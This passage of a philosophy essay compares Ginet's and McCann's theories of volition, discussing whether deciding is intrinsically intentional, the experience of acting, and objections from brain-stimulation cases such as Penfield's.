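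4. She formed *that* intention by making a still earlier decision, and so on without end.

The defender could stop at the second step by claiming that the intention just came to her, without any decision. But if she already intended to decide to take the job, the matter was practically settled, and she had nothing left to decide on Sunday evening. Shepherd asks why someone in such a case would not simply intend to do the thing itself.

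McCann avoids both problems by holding that no intention precedes the decision. When he writes "I intend to decide exactly as I do", in a passage that Shepherd quotes, he means to describe the deciding itself.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McCann holds that a decision is by its nature an act that one means to be performing. When the nurse decides to take the job, she forms an intention to take it, not an intention to take it and also to decide to take it. By Monday the deciding is over, but she still intends exactly what she intended on Sunday night. McCann also doesn't think that she has a separate intention about her own deciding.

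Heeney (2024), in *Deciding Under a Description*, gives McCann's approach some support by presenting a dilemma for anyone who thinks that a decision is intentional because of the agent's attitude towards deciding. The attitude may be too general to make sense of the nurse's deciding on this job in particular because, say, the wards in Leeds have more staff. If philosophers adjust the attitude to fix this, it no longer fits people who decide without considering any alternatives, as the nurse might have done on reading the offer. If Heeney is right, we should look for an account like McCann's, though McCann's needn't be the only one.

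Nobody decides by accident, but that may just be because of how we use the word "decision". We call a burn a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and perhaps we call the forming of an intention a decision only if it came about in the right way. If a hypnotist had planted the nurse's intention to go to Leeds, we would say that she never decided to go. If so, her inability to decide by accident is no evidence that meaning to decide is part of the act itself.

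McCann can reply by asking which earlier state is supposed to make the decision intentional, since an intention to decide what to do is too general and an intention to decide on Leeds leads to the regress. But a causal theorist isn't limited to intentions about deciding. The nurse wanted to work on a ward with enough staff, and this desire may have caused her decision in the right way. The desire isn't too general, because it favours Leeds, and it doesn't lead to the regress, because she didn't have to decide to have it. The regress therefore rules out one causal account of deciding but not others.

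Other philosophers would reject the example because they don't think that deciding is something people do. Shepherd cites Galen Strawson, who regards most decisions as a kind of rational reflex, and Wayne Wu, who is open to the view that deciding is just the automatic end of deliberation. On this view, the nurse actively thought about the offer for a week and then found herself with an intention. McCann could concede this and still maintain that willing is intrinsically intentional. But the concession would be large, since he thinks that people exercise their freedom in forming intentions as well as in carrying them out.

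### Carrying out an intention

At nine on Monday morning, the nurse picks up the phone to accept the job, as she decided to do on Sunday. The intention she formed then must be related in some way to her willing now. Most philosophers would say that the intention, which she kept overnight, and her noticing the time together caused her to will to reach for the phone. McCann (1998) argues instead for a noncausal theory of how intentions are related to actions.

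Suppose the nurse's intention, a state of mind that persisted from Sunday, caused her willing on Monday. McCann thinks the willing would then be something that happened to her once the conditions were right, like a sneeze. But carrying out an intention is something a person does, and she does it by willing. McCann concludes that the intention didn't cause the willing.

He thinks the two are connected by their content. The nurse intended to accept the job by phone, and on Monday she wills to reach for the phone with that aim. Duncan describes a similar treatment of desire, using the assassination of Lincoln. On McCann's account, the content of Booth's desire, "would that I kill Lincoln", gave him a reason for deciding to do it, but his state of desire didn't cause him to kill Lincoln. According to Duncan, McCann also appeals to how people talk, since we expect people to explain someone's willing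 by giving reasons, not causes. This is weak evidence, because people also say that a decision led them to do something, or that ambition drove them to it.

Trouble getting up in the morning illustrates part of what McCann has in mind. A man intends to get up at six. When the alarm goes off, he remembers his intention and hasn't changed his mind, but he stays in bed. Nothing is missing from the intention, but he still has to carry it out. A causal theorist can also explain this, by saying that his sleepiness was the stronger cause. McCann thinks that such explanations leave out the man himself, as though he had to wait and see which of his states would prove stronger.

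Causal theories also have trouble when a desire causes the right movement in the wrong way. In Duncan's example, Booth has Lincoln in his sights when his desire to shoot shocks him so much that his muscles clench, including those of his trigger finger, and the gun goes off. His desire caused the shooting, but the clenching of his finger was no more an action of his than a hiccup. McCann argues that nobody has managed to revise the causal theory to exclude cases like this without also excluding some genuine actions. A volitionist can exclude them easily, because Booth never willed to move his finger.

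The example of the shocked Booth supports the existence of volitions better than it supports McCann's claim that intentions don't cause them. A philosopher could agree that Booth failed to act because he didn't will, and add that he would have acted if his desire had caused him to will. To rule out this position, McCann has to rely on the thought that a willing with a cause would be something that happens to the agent. A sneeze caused by pepper does happen to a person, but the nurse's intention, unlike pepper, is part of her plans for her life. A causal theorist will say that her willing was her own doing precisely because it came from her intention.

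McCann's argument also affects when he thinks people are free. If Sunday's intention had determined Monday's willing, the nurse would have had nothing left to decide after Sunday. McCann defends a libertarian view, on which people freely form intentions and freely carry them out, and nothing determines them to do either. On this view, the nurse is free when she decides and again on Monday, when it is still up to her whether to pick up the phone.

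### Spontaneity

If nothing determines that the nurse wills to pick up the phone, McCann has to explain why her willing doesn't just happen to her. Part of his explanation is that she means to do it. The rest is spontaneity, which he takes to be the other aspect of people's control over their basic actions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The nurse's decision was spontaneous in McCann's sense because her thinking didn't produce it. She thought for a week, so the decision wasn't impulsive, but the question stayed open until she settled it by deciding. It also makes some sense to call the decision creative, since she now has an aim that she didn't have before.

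McCann needs spontaneity because meaning something to be one's own doing doesn't usually make it so. A child with an unplugged games controller means to turn the car on the screen to the left. It turns left, but only because her brother is steering. If willing is different, and meaning to will guarantees that one really does it, then willing must be active as well as directed. The encyclopedia entry treats spontaneity as the crucial aspect of McCann's account for a similar reason.

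McCann doesn't define spontaneity and thinks nobody could, because it is "incapable of being reduced to anything else". It can't just be the absence of a determining cause. On the usual interpretation of quantum physics, nothing determines when a radium atom decays, but the atom doesn't do anything in McCann's sense. Spontaneity can't be causation by the agent either, as in O'Connor's theory, because McCann rejects that theory too. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves active control a mystery, because McCann offers nothing substantive in place of the explanations he rejects.

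But every theory has to leave something undefined. O'Connor relies on causation by agents, and causal theorists say that a desire must cause an action "in the right way", which has proved very hard to spell out. Other philosophers also regard active control as irreducible, and the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Thomas Pink and David Palmer among them. The trouble with McCann's version is that he mostly says what spontaneity isn't. Someone who doubts that there is an actish quality can at least say a word silently and pay attention to what it is like, but it is less clear how they could check whether willings are spontaneous.

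Some people will also suspect that spontaneous acts would be odd exceptions in an orderly world. Duncan reports that McCann answers them by drawing on Hume, who denied that we ever find a necessary connection between a cause and its effect. If there are no such connections, a dropped stone doesn't have to fall any more than the nurse has to pick up the phone. We explain the stone's fall by its causes and the nurse's act by her intention, but neither explanation shows that nothing else could have happened. This makes human action less exceptional, but it also commits McCann to a controversial view about all of nature, which most people would want to accept or reject for reasons unrelated to action.

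### How McCann differs from Ginet

Ginet and McCann disagree about the man who tries to push with an arm that he wrongly believes is paralysed. Ginet thinks the man doesn't intend to push. McCann has to say that he does, because he thinks that willing an exertion entails intending it. This sounds odd, but McCann argues on independent grounds that people's intentions needn't be consistent with their beliefs about whether they will succeed. In Duncan's example, Booth believes that Lincoln's guards make the shooting impossible, but he tries anyway and succeeds. McCann says that Booth still shoots Lincoln intentionally.

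Audi, in *Volition, Intention, and Responsibility*, finds it plausible that people can't intend to do something if they think they will probably fail, although they can still try to do it in the hope of succeeding. This favours Ginet, but Audi also doubts that people can really try to do what they believe to be impossible. In his example, a small elderly man pushes against a heavy truck on level ground, believing he can't move it. Audi thinks the man is pushing the truck, but perhaps not really trying to roll it. By the same standard, Ginet's man may not really be trying to push with his arm. Yet his arm does go up, so he must be doing something. Ginet's example is too unusual to show whether he or McCann is right.

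Even if Ginet is right about this man, McCann could be right that willing is intrinsically intentional, because intending to will isn't the same as intending to push. The man did at least mean to will. Absent-minded actions are a harder test for McCann. Someone drums her fingers on the table throughout a meeting, and is surprised when a colleague asks her to stop. Ginet doesn't require voluntary exertions to be intentional, so he can accept that she wasn't drumming intentionally. He does have to say that each tap seemed to her to be her doing. McCann has to say that she meant to will each tap. He could reply that meaning to will a tap takes no planning and hardly any attention. But then she "means" to will the taps in a much weaker sense than the nurse means to take the job, and it is hard to tell how much he is claiming.

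Ginet and McCann also look for different things in a volition. Ginet is interested in how willing seems to the person who wills. Shepherd's *The Experience of Trying* quotes a passage in which Ginet recalls voluntarily moving his tongue after an injection at the dentist's. He felt nothing and had the illusion that his will wasn't engaging his tongue. James's subject had the opposite illusion, thinking his arm had gone up when it had stayed on the table. Both cases separate willing from what the body does, but Ginet uses his to draw attention to an experience, while McCann uses cases like James's to argue that the person is doing something.

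This difference carries over to their marks of action. Ginet's actish quality is a feel that could be exactly the same whether the nurse decides to take the job or to turn it down. McCann's mark is a kind of directedness, because nobody can mean without meaning to do something in particular. The nurse means to decide exactly as she does, so she would have meant something different if she had decided to stay where she was. Whether she also experiences this meaning is a separate question.

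McCann avoids Ginet's difficulty with the baby who grabs a rattle because he doesn't treat a person's meaning to will as part of what the person wills. On his view, the baby has to mean to will, but it doesn't need a thought about its own willing.

Ginet's and McCann's views of freedom differ more than they first appear to. Both require that nothing determine a free action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ginet also requires that the agent not be subject to an irresistible compulsion, so an addict with an irresistible craving acts, but not freely. In a later chapter, *Can an Indeterministic Cause Leave a Choice Up to the Agent?*, Ginet argues against Robert Kane that a free action can't have any cause at all. Kane thinks that free choices can have causes as long as these leave the outcome open.

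McCann's stated condition is weaker than Ginet's later one, because he requires only that nothing determine the act. But his argument about carrying out intentions seems to commit him to more. He thinks that if an intention had caused the nurse's willing, the willing would have happened to her and so would not have been an action at all, even an unfree one. Unlike Ginet's account of action, McCann's seems to depend on whether determinism is true, because he thinks a willing has to be spontaneous to be an act, and it is hard to see how it could be spontaneous if the past had already settled that it would occur. Someone who accepted McCann's account and suspected that determinism is true would therefore have to suspect that nobody has ever acted.

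## Whether acting has its own experience, and whether both marks depend on it

Ginet's account depends on acting having its own experience. If it has none, no mental event has the actish quality, and by his criterion no one has ever acted. McCann writes about what people intend to do, not how doing it feels, so it is harder to tell how his account would be affected.

### Raising an arm and having it raised

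The usual argument for an experience of acting compares two movements that are as alike as possible. A woman at the physiotherapist's raises her arm to shoulder height. Then she relaxes, and the physiotherapist lifts the same arm through the same arc at the same speed. She experiences the two movements differently, and defenders of the argument conclude that acting itself adds something to her experience.

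In *The Proprietary Nature of Agentive Experience*, Mylopoulos (2022) relies on this kind of contrast because she doesn't think introspection can settle the matter. One person who pays attention while moving finds only the sight and feel of a moving body, perhaps with some thoughts about what to do, while another also finds a clear sense of being the one who acts. Neither can convince the other from their reports alone. But nearly everyone agrees that the two arm movements feel different, so both sides have to explain the difference.

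Mylopoulos sets two conditions for an experience of acting. It can't be a variety of some familiar experience, as seeing red is a variety of seeing. It must also typically be present when people act and absent when they don't. She allows exceptions, such as a dreamer who seems to herself to be flying, or a sleepwalker who walks with no sense of doing so.

Ginet thinks every simple mental act has the actish quality, so he can't allow all of these exceptions. The dreamer is consistent with his view, because she may really will to move even though she doesn't move. But if the sleepwalker wills his steps and this willing lacks the quality, Ginet is wrong. So even if the contrast argument succeeds, it shows only that acting ordinarily has its own experience, which is less than Ginet claims.

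### Sensation, surprise or judgement

The two arm movements differ in bodily sensation, since the woman's muscles tense when she raises her arm and stay slack when the physiotherapist lifts it. A sceptic might say that this is the only difference. Bayne (2008), in *The Phenomenology of Agency*, replies that muscles also tense in a spasm, which doesn't feel like acting. He adds that people experience deciding and concentrating as things they do, but not as movements inside the head. Ginet's example of silent speech supports the same point more strongly. Faint sensations in the tongue or throat could explain the difference only if they accompanied the word the speaker says and not the word that comes unbidden.

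A lack of surprise doesn't fully explain how raising an arm differs from having it raised, though Wittgenstein's remark about surprise suggests that it might. The woman sees the physiotherapist take hold of her wrist, so the lift doesn't surprise her. People who have been hiccuping for a while are seldom surprised by the next hiccup, but it still doesn't feel like something they do.

Mylopoulos discusses a better version of this idea from Jesse Prinz. Prinz thinks that being moved comes with a feeling of passivity and that controlling a movement has no feeling of its own. On his view, the woman feels passive when the physiotherapist lifts her arm. When she raises it herself, she doesn't feel passive, but she has no feeling of control either.

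Prinz is surprisingly hard to refute with thought experiments. Terry Horgan asks us to imagine an exact physical duplicate of a normal woman, with all her sensations, who experiences each of her movements as if it were a knee jerk. He thinks the duplicate would lack the woman's experience of acting. Mylopoulos objects that we may only be imagining someone who feels passive all the time. Prinz could imagine that too, so the example doesn't count against him.

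Medical cases are more useful but not decisive. Some people with brain damage have an "anarchic hand", which makes purposeful movements that they disown. One such patient, Mrs GP, was at dinner with her family and the neurologist Sergio Della Sala when, to her dismay, her left hand put leftover fish bones in her mouth and then grabbed the ice cream her brother was eating. Bayne thinks that patients like her disown these movements because they lack the normal experience of doing. Prinz can say instead that they have acquired a feeling of passivity and never had an experience of doing.

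Mylopoulos answers that the experience of acting has parts that can vary separately. She distinguishes the sense of being the one who acts (authorship) from the sense of how well the action is going (control). A right-handed man who writes his name with each hand in turn has a sense of authorship both times, but feels more in control with his right hand. Prinz can't easily explain this difference by whether the man feels passive, because the man doesn't feel that anyone is moving his left hand.

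An experiment by Dorit Wenke and colleagues supports the distinction. Participants pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow. Just before each arrow appeared, the experimenters flashed another one, too briefly to be noticed, that pointed in the same or the opposite direction. A patch of colour followed each key press, and its colour depended on whether the two arrows had matched. Participants felt more control over the colours that followed matching arrows. They had pressed the keys themselves every time, so their sense of control varied without any change in their authorship.

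This is good evidence that control has a feeling of its own, but Ginet needs a feeling of authorship. Prinz could accept that people feel how well an action is going and still deny that being its author feels like anything. A better reply to him comes from a study by Simon Gandevia and colleagues, which Mylopoulos uses for a different purpose. Three people tried to move a limb that the researchers had paralysed with a drug, and all three reported a strong sense of effort, as if they were trying to move something immensely heavy. A mere absence of passivity can't explain this, because the limb wasn't moving and they were reporting a feeling they had. But great effort is unusual, so Ginet still has to argue that a fainter version of this experience is present when someone picks up a cup of tea.

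The remaining sceptical suggestion is that the woman simply judges that she is raising her arm. Bayne replies by comparing the case to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. He thinks experience and judgement can also conflict in action. His example is a patient with an anarchic left hand and "utilisation behaviour" in his right. People with utilisation behaviour can't help using whatever is in front of them, and may put on several pairs of sunglasses at once. The patient was troubled only by his left hand. Bayne suggests that one could persuade such a man that the movements of both hands, or of neither, were his own actions without changing his experience of them.

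That is only a prediction, but a remark by an anarchic hand patient supports it: "Of course I know it's me, it just doesn't feel like me". The patient makes the judgement that people normally make about their own movements but still lacks the feeling, so the feeling can't be the judgement.

### Deciding, trying and doing

Thor Grünbaum, whom Mylopoulos also discusses, is a more careful sceptic. He accepts that acting has a characteristic experience, but thinks it is made up of intentions, expectations about what one will perceive, and the perceptions themselves. The woman intends to raise her arm, expects to feel it rise and then feels it rise. On this view, the experience has no further actish quality.

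Kriegel (2013), in *Understanding conative phenomenology*, disagrees, because he thinks that deciding and trying have a feel that perception can't supply. He takes much of his description from the French philosopher Paul Ricœur. In Kriegel's example, a man called Aristide finds some leftover chocolate cake. He would like to eat it, but he also wants to lose weight. He hesitates, then suddenly decides to throw it away. Ricœur compares the feeling of having decided to being charged like a battery, and trying discharges the battery. Aristide's desire to lose weight would lead him to act only if nothing outweighed it, whereas his decision commits him to acting.

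Kriegel gives trying the role that Ginet gives volition. He thinks trying is the purely mental part of an action, and so what remains when we subtract the arm's going up from someone's raising it. Suppose a brain in a vat has exactly the experiences of someone typing. It has no fingers and types nothing, but Kriegel thinks it is still, in a good sense, trying to type.

One objection is that people don't usually experience themselves as trying. Someone who clenches a fist experiences clenching it. Kriegel answers that people experience every trying as successful, just as they experience hallucinating as seeing. This fits the man in James's experiment, who was surprised to find his arm still on the table. Bayne points out that he would have had no reason for surprise if he had experienced himself as merely trying to raise it.

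Mylopoulos is not satisfied with this answer. A person who hallucinates is at least aware of seeming to see. If trying is just a conscious intention at work, as Shepherd has suggested, then by the same reasoning a person who tries should be aware of intending to do something, but the sense of authorship is a sense of *doing* something.

She also appeals to the timing experiments that Benjamin Libet made famous. On average, people reported becoming aware of a decision to move about 200 milliseconds before the movement began, and becoming aware of moving about 86 milliseconds before it began. If these reports are accurate, the experience of acting is different from the experience of deciding, and it can't be a sensation of the movement because it comes before the muscles do anything. This timing would fit Ginet's view very well, since he places volition at roughly that point.

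But the gap between the two reports is only about a tenth of a second, and people's judgements of such times are easy to disturb. When William Banks and Eve Isham played a tone suggesting that participants had moved up to 60 milliseconds later than they had, the participants' estimates shifted with it. Mylopoulos replies that people may be directly aware of their decisions even if a misleading tone can interfere with their reports. She is right, but the figures are still weak evidence for two separate experiences. The anarchic hand is better evidence against Grünbaum, because it moves much as a normal hand does and presumably produces much the same bodily sensations, yet the patient has no sense of authorship. Grünbaum could still point out that the patient didn't intend the movement.

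Mylopoulos's own theory of the experience of acting helps Ginet less than her replies to the sceptics do. She suggests that to experience oneself as acting is to be in a further mental state that represents oneself as acting. The sense of control, on this theory, is a kind of monitoring, like the feeling that a forgotten name will soon come back. But if the experience represents an action accurately, there must already be an action to represent, so the experience can't be what makes the event an action.

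Ginet has to reject this theory because he thinks the actish quality is the way a volition itself occurs, not an awareness of the volition in a second state. He can therefore answer Christine Korsgaard, who argues that nobody can experience activity as such because experiencing something partly consists in receiving it passively. Bayne replies that people also form beliefs passively, yet can have beliefs about activity. Ginet can go further and deny that people receive the actish quality at all, since it belongs to what they are doing.

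The contrast argument doesn't show whether Ginet or Mylopoulos is right. The woman's two arm movements would feel different to her whether her willing had a quality of its own or she had a separate awareness of herself as acting. Ginet therefore needs another argument to show that the experience belongs to the act. This seems a bigger problem for him than the sceptics' denial that there is any such experience.

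### Oneself as the source

Horgan gives the best-known description of what acting is like in *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, using the example of someone who raises a hand and closes it into a fist. People experience the hand as moved by themselves, which Horgan calls the experience of "self as source". This differs from wishing for the hand to rise and finding that, by coincidence, it does. It also differs from watching the wish push the hand up, as one might watch one billiard ball strike another.

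Horgan thinks the experience of acting usually includes purpose and freedom too. Someone arriving at the office takes out the keys, finds the right one and turns it in the lock without deliberating, but still has a sense of doing this to get in, and a sense that they could have done otherwise. He thinks this sense of freedom persists even when someone hands over a wallet at gunpoint, though refusing would be foolish.

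Philosophers disagree about how literally to take this. In his survey, Bayne distinguishes several things the experience might represent: one's intentions as causing the movement, oneself as causing it, or oneself as free. Some philosophers who can't find any experience of agent causation in themselves suggest that people experience themselves as causes only through their states of mind. Bayne compares this to seeing a child run from a barking dog. We see the dog as making the child run, but only through its barking.

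The experience might also represent nothing. Bayne calls this the "raw feels" account and finds it most convincing for the feeling of effort. The feeling of effort in finishing a set of press-ups, for example, doesn't seem to be accurate or inaccurate. In 2008 he knew of nobody who had defended such an account of the experience of acting. The account would suit Ginet in one way, because a raw feel can't mislead anyone about agent causation. But he couldn't then explain why this feel, and not an itch, should make an event an action. The words "as if I make it happen" do connect the quality with acting, but they seem to describe something the experience represents.

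Bayne lists Ginet among the philosophers who have some sympathy for the view that people experience themselves as agent-causes, though he adds that these philosophers needn't believe in agent causation. That view is hard to reconcile with the "as if" in Ginet's description. But Ginet can't defend the "as if" merely by arguing that agent causation is impossible. Bayne points out that M. C. Escher's drawings seem to show impossible things, so an experience of acting could represent something impossible too.

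Horgan and Timmons (2022), in *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?*, provide a better way to defend the "as if". They distinguish between *not* experiencing an action as the effect of earlier states and experiencing it as *not* the effect of earlier states. Someone looking at a closed box doesn't see a clock inside, but doesn't see that there is no clock inside either. Horgan and Timmons think the experience of acting also leaves open whether earlier states caused the action. They argue that introspection alone can't rule out this view, and that people easily confuse the two possibilities.

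They also explain why the confusion is tempting. When people see one thing cause another, they usually see something like a collision, and an action doesn't feel like that. But plenty of causal processes don't look or feel like collisions, including the ones that control heartbeat and digestion. So an action that doesn't feel like the effect of a collision doesn't necessarily feel uncaused.

If Horgan and Timmons are right, Ginet can say that people experience themselves as the source of what they do without having any illusion of agent causation. But causal theorists can accept this experience too. Horgan thinks it could be accurate even if a person's own mental states cause the action. The experience of acting would then give Ginet no evidence that volitions lack causes.

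### What it is to mean to decide

The nurse who decided to take the job in Leeds meant to decide as she did. McCann denies that her meaning to do so was part of what she decided, or a further intention. This leaves at least three possible accounts of what it consists in.

Perhaps intending to decide is a felt quality of deciding, part of what deciding is like. McCann's phrase "I intend to decide exactly as I do" suggests this, since it describes a decision from the point of view of the person making it. Such a quality could be present in the decision without being part of what the nurse decides. Horgan and Timmons draw a similar comparison with vision, where the point from which someone sees a room is part of the experience but isn't one of the things seen.

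Ricœur describes something very close to this. According to Kriegel, he thinks that a person who decides is dimly aware of being the one who decides, and that this awareness is itself active, so that people also determine themselves when they decide what to do. Kriegel finds the idea attractive but doesn't commit to it, because people also seem to be aware of their decisions in the ordinary way, as facts about themselves.

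On this reading, McCann's mark is similar to Ginet's, and he too faces the dispute about whether acting has its own experience. His best argument, the regress of decisions, also no longer supports his mark. It suggests that no earlier intention makes the nurse's decision intentional, but it doesn't show that a feeling does. Feeling that one means something is often different from meaning it. A man can announce, with a strong feeling of resolve, that he is giving up smoking, and not mean it. McCann would have to explain why this can't happen with willing.

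The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes a theory on which some mental states are about things because of what it is like to be in them, and every other kind of aboutness derives at least partly from this one. Horgan, who holds a view of this kind, points out that hoping a candidate will win is different from wondering whether she will, although both are about the same outcome. Similarly, meaning to decide could be found only in conscious thought, as a feature of the kind of thought that deciding is rather than of what the decision is about.

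Several of McCann's claims fit this reading. McCann treats willing as a kind of thought, and holds that forming an intention is by its nature a piece of reasoning. The reading also makes sense of the word "intrinsic". On the theories that Horgan opposes, a thought is about something because of its causal, historical or evolutionary connections with the world outside the thinker. If a willing got all its direction that way, it would be hard to call it intentional by its own nature. On Horgan's view, the direction of some thoughts depends only on conscious experience.

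McCann would then have to depend on a disputed theory of the mind, one that makes unconscious willing very awkward for him. The nurse still intends to take the job while she is asleep on Sunday night. Defenders of the theory can say that her sleeping intention gets its direction from conscious states, which is no problem for McCann. But he can't say the same about a willing, because a willing that got its direction from some other state would not be intentional by its own nature. He would have to hold that every willing is conscious, including the willing of each tap when the woman absent-mindedly drums her fingers.

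Horgan and Tienson (2002) reject a common picture on which the felt side of the mind is independent of its directedness. On this picture, pains and itches have a feel but aren't about anything, while a belief is about something whether or not it has a feel. The nurse could therefore mean to decide as she does without any experience of meaning it.

McCann's arguments fit this reading best. He argues that a person can't decide by accident and that an earlier intention can't be what makes a decision intentional. Both claims would be just as plausible if deciding felt like nothing. The same is true of the point that a patient can try to move a paralysed arm when the doctor asks, or refuse to.

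But McCann would then have to explain what gives a willing its direction, and the usual explanations that don't appeal to experience appeal to causes instead. A state might count as an intention to stand up because it normally makes people stand up, or because of what normally produces it. If willing gets its direction this way, then whether the agent means to will depends on how the willing is related to other things, and McCann has moved most of the way to the causal theory. If he refuses any such explanation, he has to accept the agent's meaning to will as another basic fact about willing, besides its spontaneity.

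McCann's statements don't settle which reading is right. His arguments support the third, but the second better explains how an act could be intentional by its own nature. The first has the least support, since it rests mostly on his phrasing.

The choice of reading determines whether McCann's account depends on experience. Ginet's criterion is phenomenal by definition, since the actish quality is a way that a mental event seems to its subject. McCann's is phenomenal only on the first two readings. If Prinz is right that controlling a movement feels like nothing, Ginet has to give up his mark of action. McCann could keep his by adopting the third reading, if he could explain how a willing can be directed at something without appealing to how it feels or what it causes.

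## Whether the inner mark is enough: acts produced by brain stimulation

### The surgeon's switch

Suppose a surgeon stimulates a woman's brain with an electrode while she is awake, and she silently says "Thursday". Saying the word has the full actish quality. It feels to her just as it would if she were saying it to fix the date of an appointment in her mind, and not like a word that comes to her unbidden. But she has no appointment on Thursday, and she neither wants nor intends to say the word. By stimulating a different spot, the surgeon might make her will an upward push, and her hand would rise from the table.

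Ginet allows in *On Action* that something like this could happen. His criterion all but commits him to this, because it concerns what a mental event is like and places no limits on what might cause it. By that criterion, the woman's silent word is an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an event produced this way hardly seems to be an exercise of her agency. Nothing she wanted or planned helped to produce it. The surgeon picked the moment, and placing the electrode slightly differently might have produced "Friday" instead.

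The same objection applies to McCann. If willing is intentional by its own nature, whatever came before it, it is hard to see why an electrode couldn't produce an intentional willing. The woman would then mean to will the upward push, in the only sense McCann requires, even though the idea of pushing did not come from her.

The objection to counting the stimulated word as an action must depend on two facts together, that the woman had no desire or intention to say it and that someone else caused her to say it. The first is not enough alone, because people also hum and doodle on a whim, and those are actions. Nor is the second, because a doctor who asks a patient to lift an arm also causes the patient to do something. Someone humming on a whim would stop if she noticed a sleeping baby, and a patient can refuse the doctor's request. The electrode bypasses this kind of control, so nothing else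 in the woman's mind affects whether she says "Thursday".

This is a good reason to doubt that she exercised her agency. But the reason depends on how the event is related to the rest of her mind, and Ginet and McCann deny that such relations make an event an action. It may therefore not persuade someone already convinced by the example of silent speech. Others will think the electrode case shows what that example left out.

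### An action, but not a free one

Ginet can accept that the woman acted but deny that she acted freely, since he treats these as separate questions. If the current made it inevitable that she would say "Thursday", she was not free.

This view has some plausibility. If the surgeon had caused her pain instead, the pain would have been real and hers. Ginet thinks that whether an event is an action likewise depends on what the event is in itself. The woman could also still tell the word she said from one that just popped into her head.

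But she is very different from most people who act unfreely. Someone held at gunpoint hands over a wallet because he wants to stay alive, and an addict gives in to a craving because he wants the drug. The woman's word has no connection with anything she wants. She seems to lack more than freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often think that even unfree action involves active control over what one does.

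In a passage on The Information Philosopher, Ginet says that a person's simple mental acts are "determined or controlled by me, provided they are free". Since the woman's word wasn't free, this gives no reason to think that she controlled it. He therefore seems to have to accept that people don't control some of their actions. That position is consistent, but it is a serious problem for a theory meant to explain how what people do differs from what merely happens to them, because the stimulated word looks like both.

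The problem is worse if the electrode is unreliable. Suppose that the current produces the word only half the time, and that nothing determines whether it will work on a given occasion. When it does work, the word has the actish quality and nothing earlier determined it. By the condition in Ginet's 1997 paper, the woman determined it herself, and it looks like a free action. It is much harder to believe that she acted freely than that she acted unfreely. Ginet can avoid this conclusion by relying on his later view that a free action can't have any cause. The current did cause the word, even though it might have failed to, so on that view the action wasn't free.

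McCann can't say that the woman acted unfreely, because he thinks a caused willing would be something that happened to her, and so not an action at all.

### A real willing or the impression of one

McCann could instead deny that an electrode can produce a real willing. Stimulating the visual part of the brain can make someone see a flash when there is no light. Perhaps stimulating some other part could give the woman the impression of willing when she willed nothing. McCann has a reason to say this, since he thinks willing is spontaneous by nature, and an event that an electrode forces on someone isn't spontaneous.

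But he also thinks that spontaneity is intrinsic to the act. Suppose two willings are exactly alike in themselves, one produced by an electrode and the other uncaused. If only the uncaused one is spontaneous, then spontaneity depends on how a willing came about, so it isn't intrinsic. If both are spontaneous, then an electrode can produce a spontaneous willing, and the objection still applies.

McCann could reply that two such willings can't be exactly alike. Whatever the electrode produced would differ in itself from a real willing, even if the woman couldn't tell. This reply is consistent, but it means people can't be sure from their own point of view that they have ever willed anything. It also weakens his point that nobody can decide by accident. The nurse who took the job in Leeds couldn't have decided by accident, but she could have had the impression of deciding without having decided.

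Ginet can't use this reply, because he can't separate the impression from the real thing. The actish quality is like pain, in that whatever seems in every way like a pain is one, whereas a flash can appear when there is no light. If it seems to the woman in every respect as if she makes the word occur, the word has the quality, and by Ginet's criterion she has acted. At most, he could say that electrodes don't in fact produce this quality, a claim that experiments could test.

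### A condition on where the event came from

Ginet or McCann could also revise their theories so that a mental event is an action only if it has the right inner mark and comes about in an acceptable way. This would imply that the woman didn't act, but it would abandon the central claim of both theories, that a basic action is an action because of what it is in itself.

It is also hard to say which origins are acceptable. We can't require that nothing outside the agent caused the event, because a doctor's request may well cause a patient's volition to lift an arm. Ruling out interference by other people isn't enough, since a small epileptic discharge could in principle produce the same word without a surgeon. A more promising requirement is that the event did not bypass the agent's desires and intentions. But if a volition has to come about through the agent's desires and intentions, the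 account becomes the causal theory with an actish quality added.

The causal theory can easily explain why the woman in the original case didn't act, since no desire or intention caused her to say "Thursday". But this theory also has trouble if the surgeon instead produces an intention to say "Thursday", and that intention causes her to say it in the ordinary way. The causal theorist then has to count her saying the word as an action, although the surgeon caused it just as much as before.

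Causal theorists can point out that the new intention would have to compete with the woman's other desires, and that she might drop it. This difference matters only if she has time to reconsider before she speaks. They will probably have to say that she acted but that someone had manipulated her, which is close to what Ginet says about the original case. So brain stimulation is a problem for everyone, though the causal theorist can at least connect what she did with one of her intentions.

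### Movements that Penfield's patients disowned

The objection requires only that a case like the woman's be possible, so it does not depend on anyone having produced one. But experiments can help show whether stimulation produces willing, the impression of willing, or neither.

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on people with severe epilepsy in the mid-twentieth century. He kept many of them awake under local anaesthetic so that he could stimulate parts of the brain and learn what they did before removing any tissue. According to Athabasca University's *Why pioneer neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield said the mind is more than the brain*, he could make patients' arms move, but they always knew that he was causing the movement, and he couldn't make them believe that they were.

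Penfield concluded that the will is not part of the brain. In an interview for Mind Matters (2020), an outlet that argues for such views, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor says that Penfield began his career as a materialist and operated on perhaps a thousand or more patients. But Penfield's failure to produce a willing at the sites he stimulated doesn't show that no site would produce one. Ordinary willing might also depend on a pattern of activity across many areas, which a single electrode could not reproduce.

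Penfield's result gives Ginet some support, because it suggests that making a person's arm move doesn't also produce the actish quality. The patients experienced their arm movements as the surgeon's doing, and by Ginet's criterion, too, they hadn't acted. The result helps McCann less, because he needs stimulation to produce a false impression of willing, and Penfield's patients had no such impression.

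### Urges to move

Fried, Katz and colleagues came closer to producing something like a willing in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation* (1991). They studied the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements and lies on the inner surface of each half of the brain. Thirteen people with epilepsy had electrodes in place for several days before possible surgery. While a patient named pictures on cards, the researchers stimulated one site at a time for up to five seconds, gradually increasing the current.

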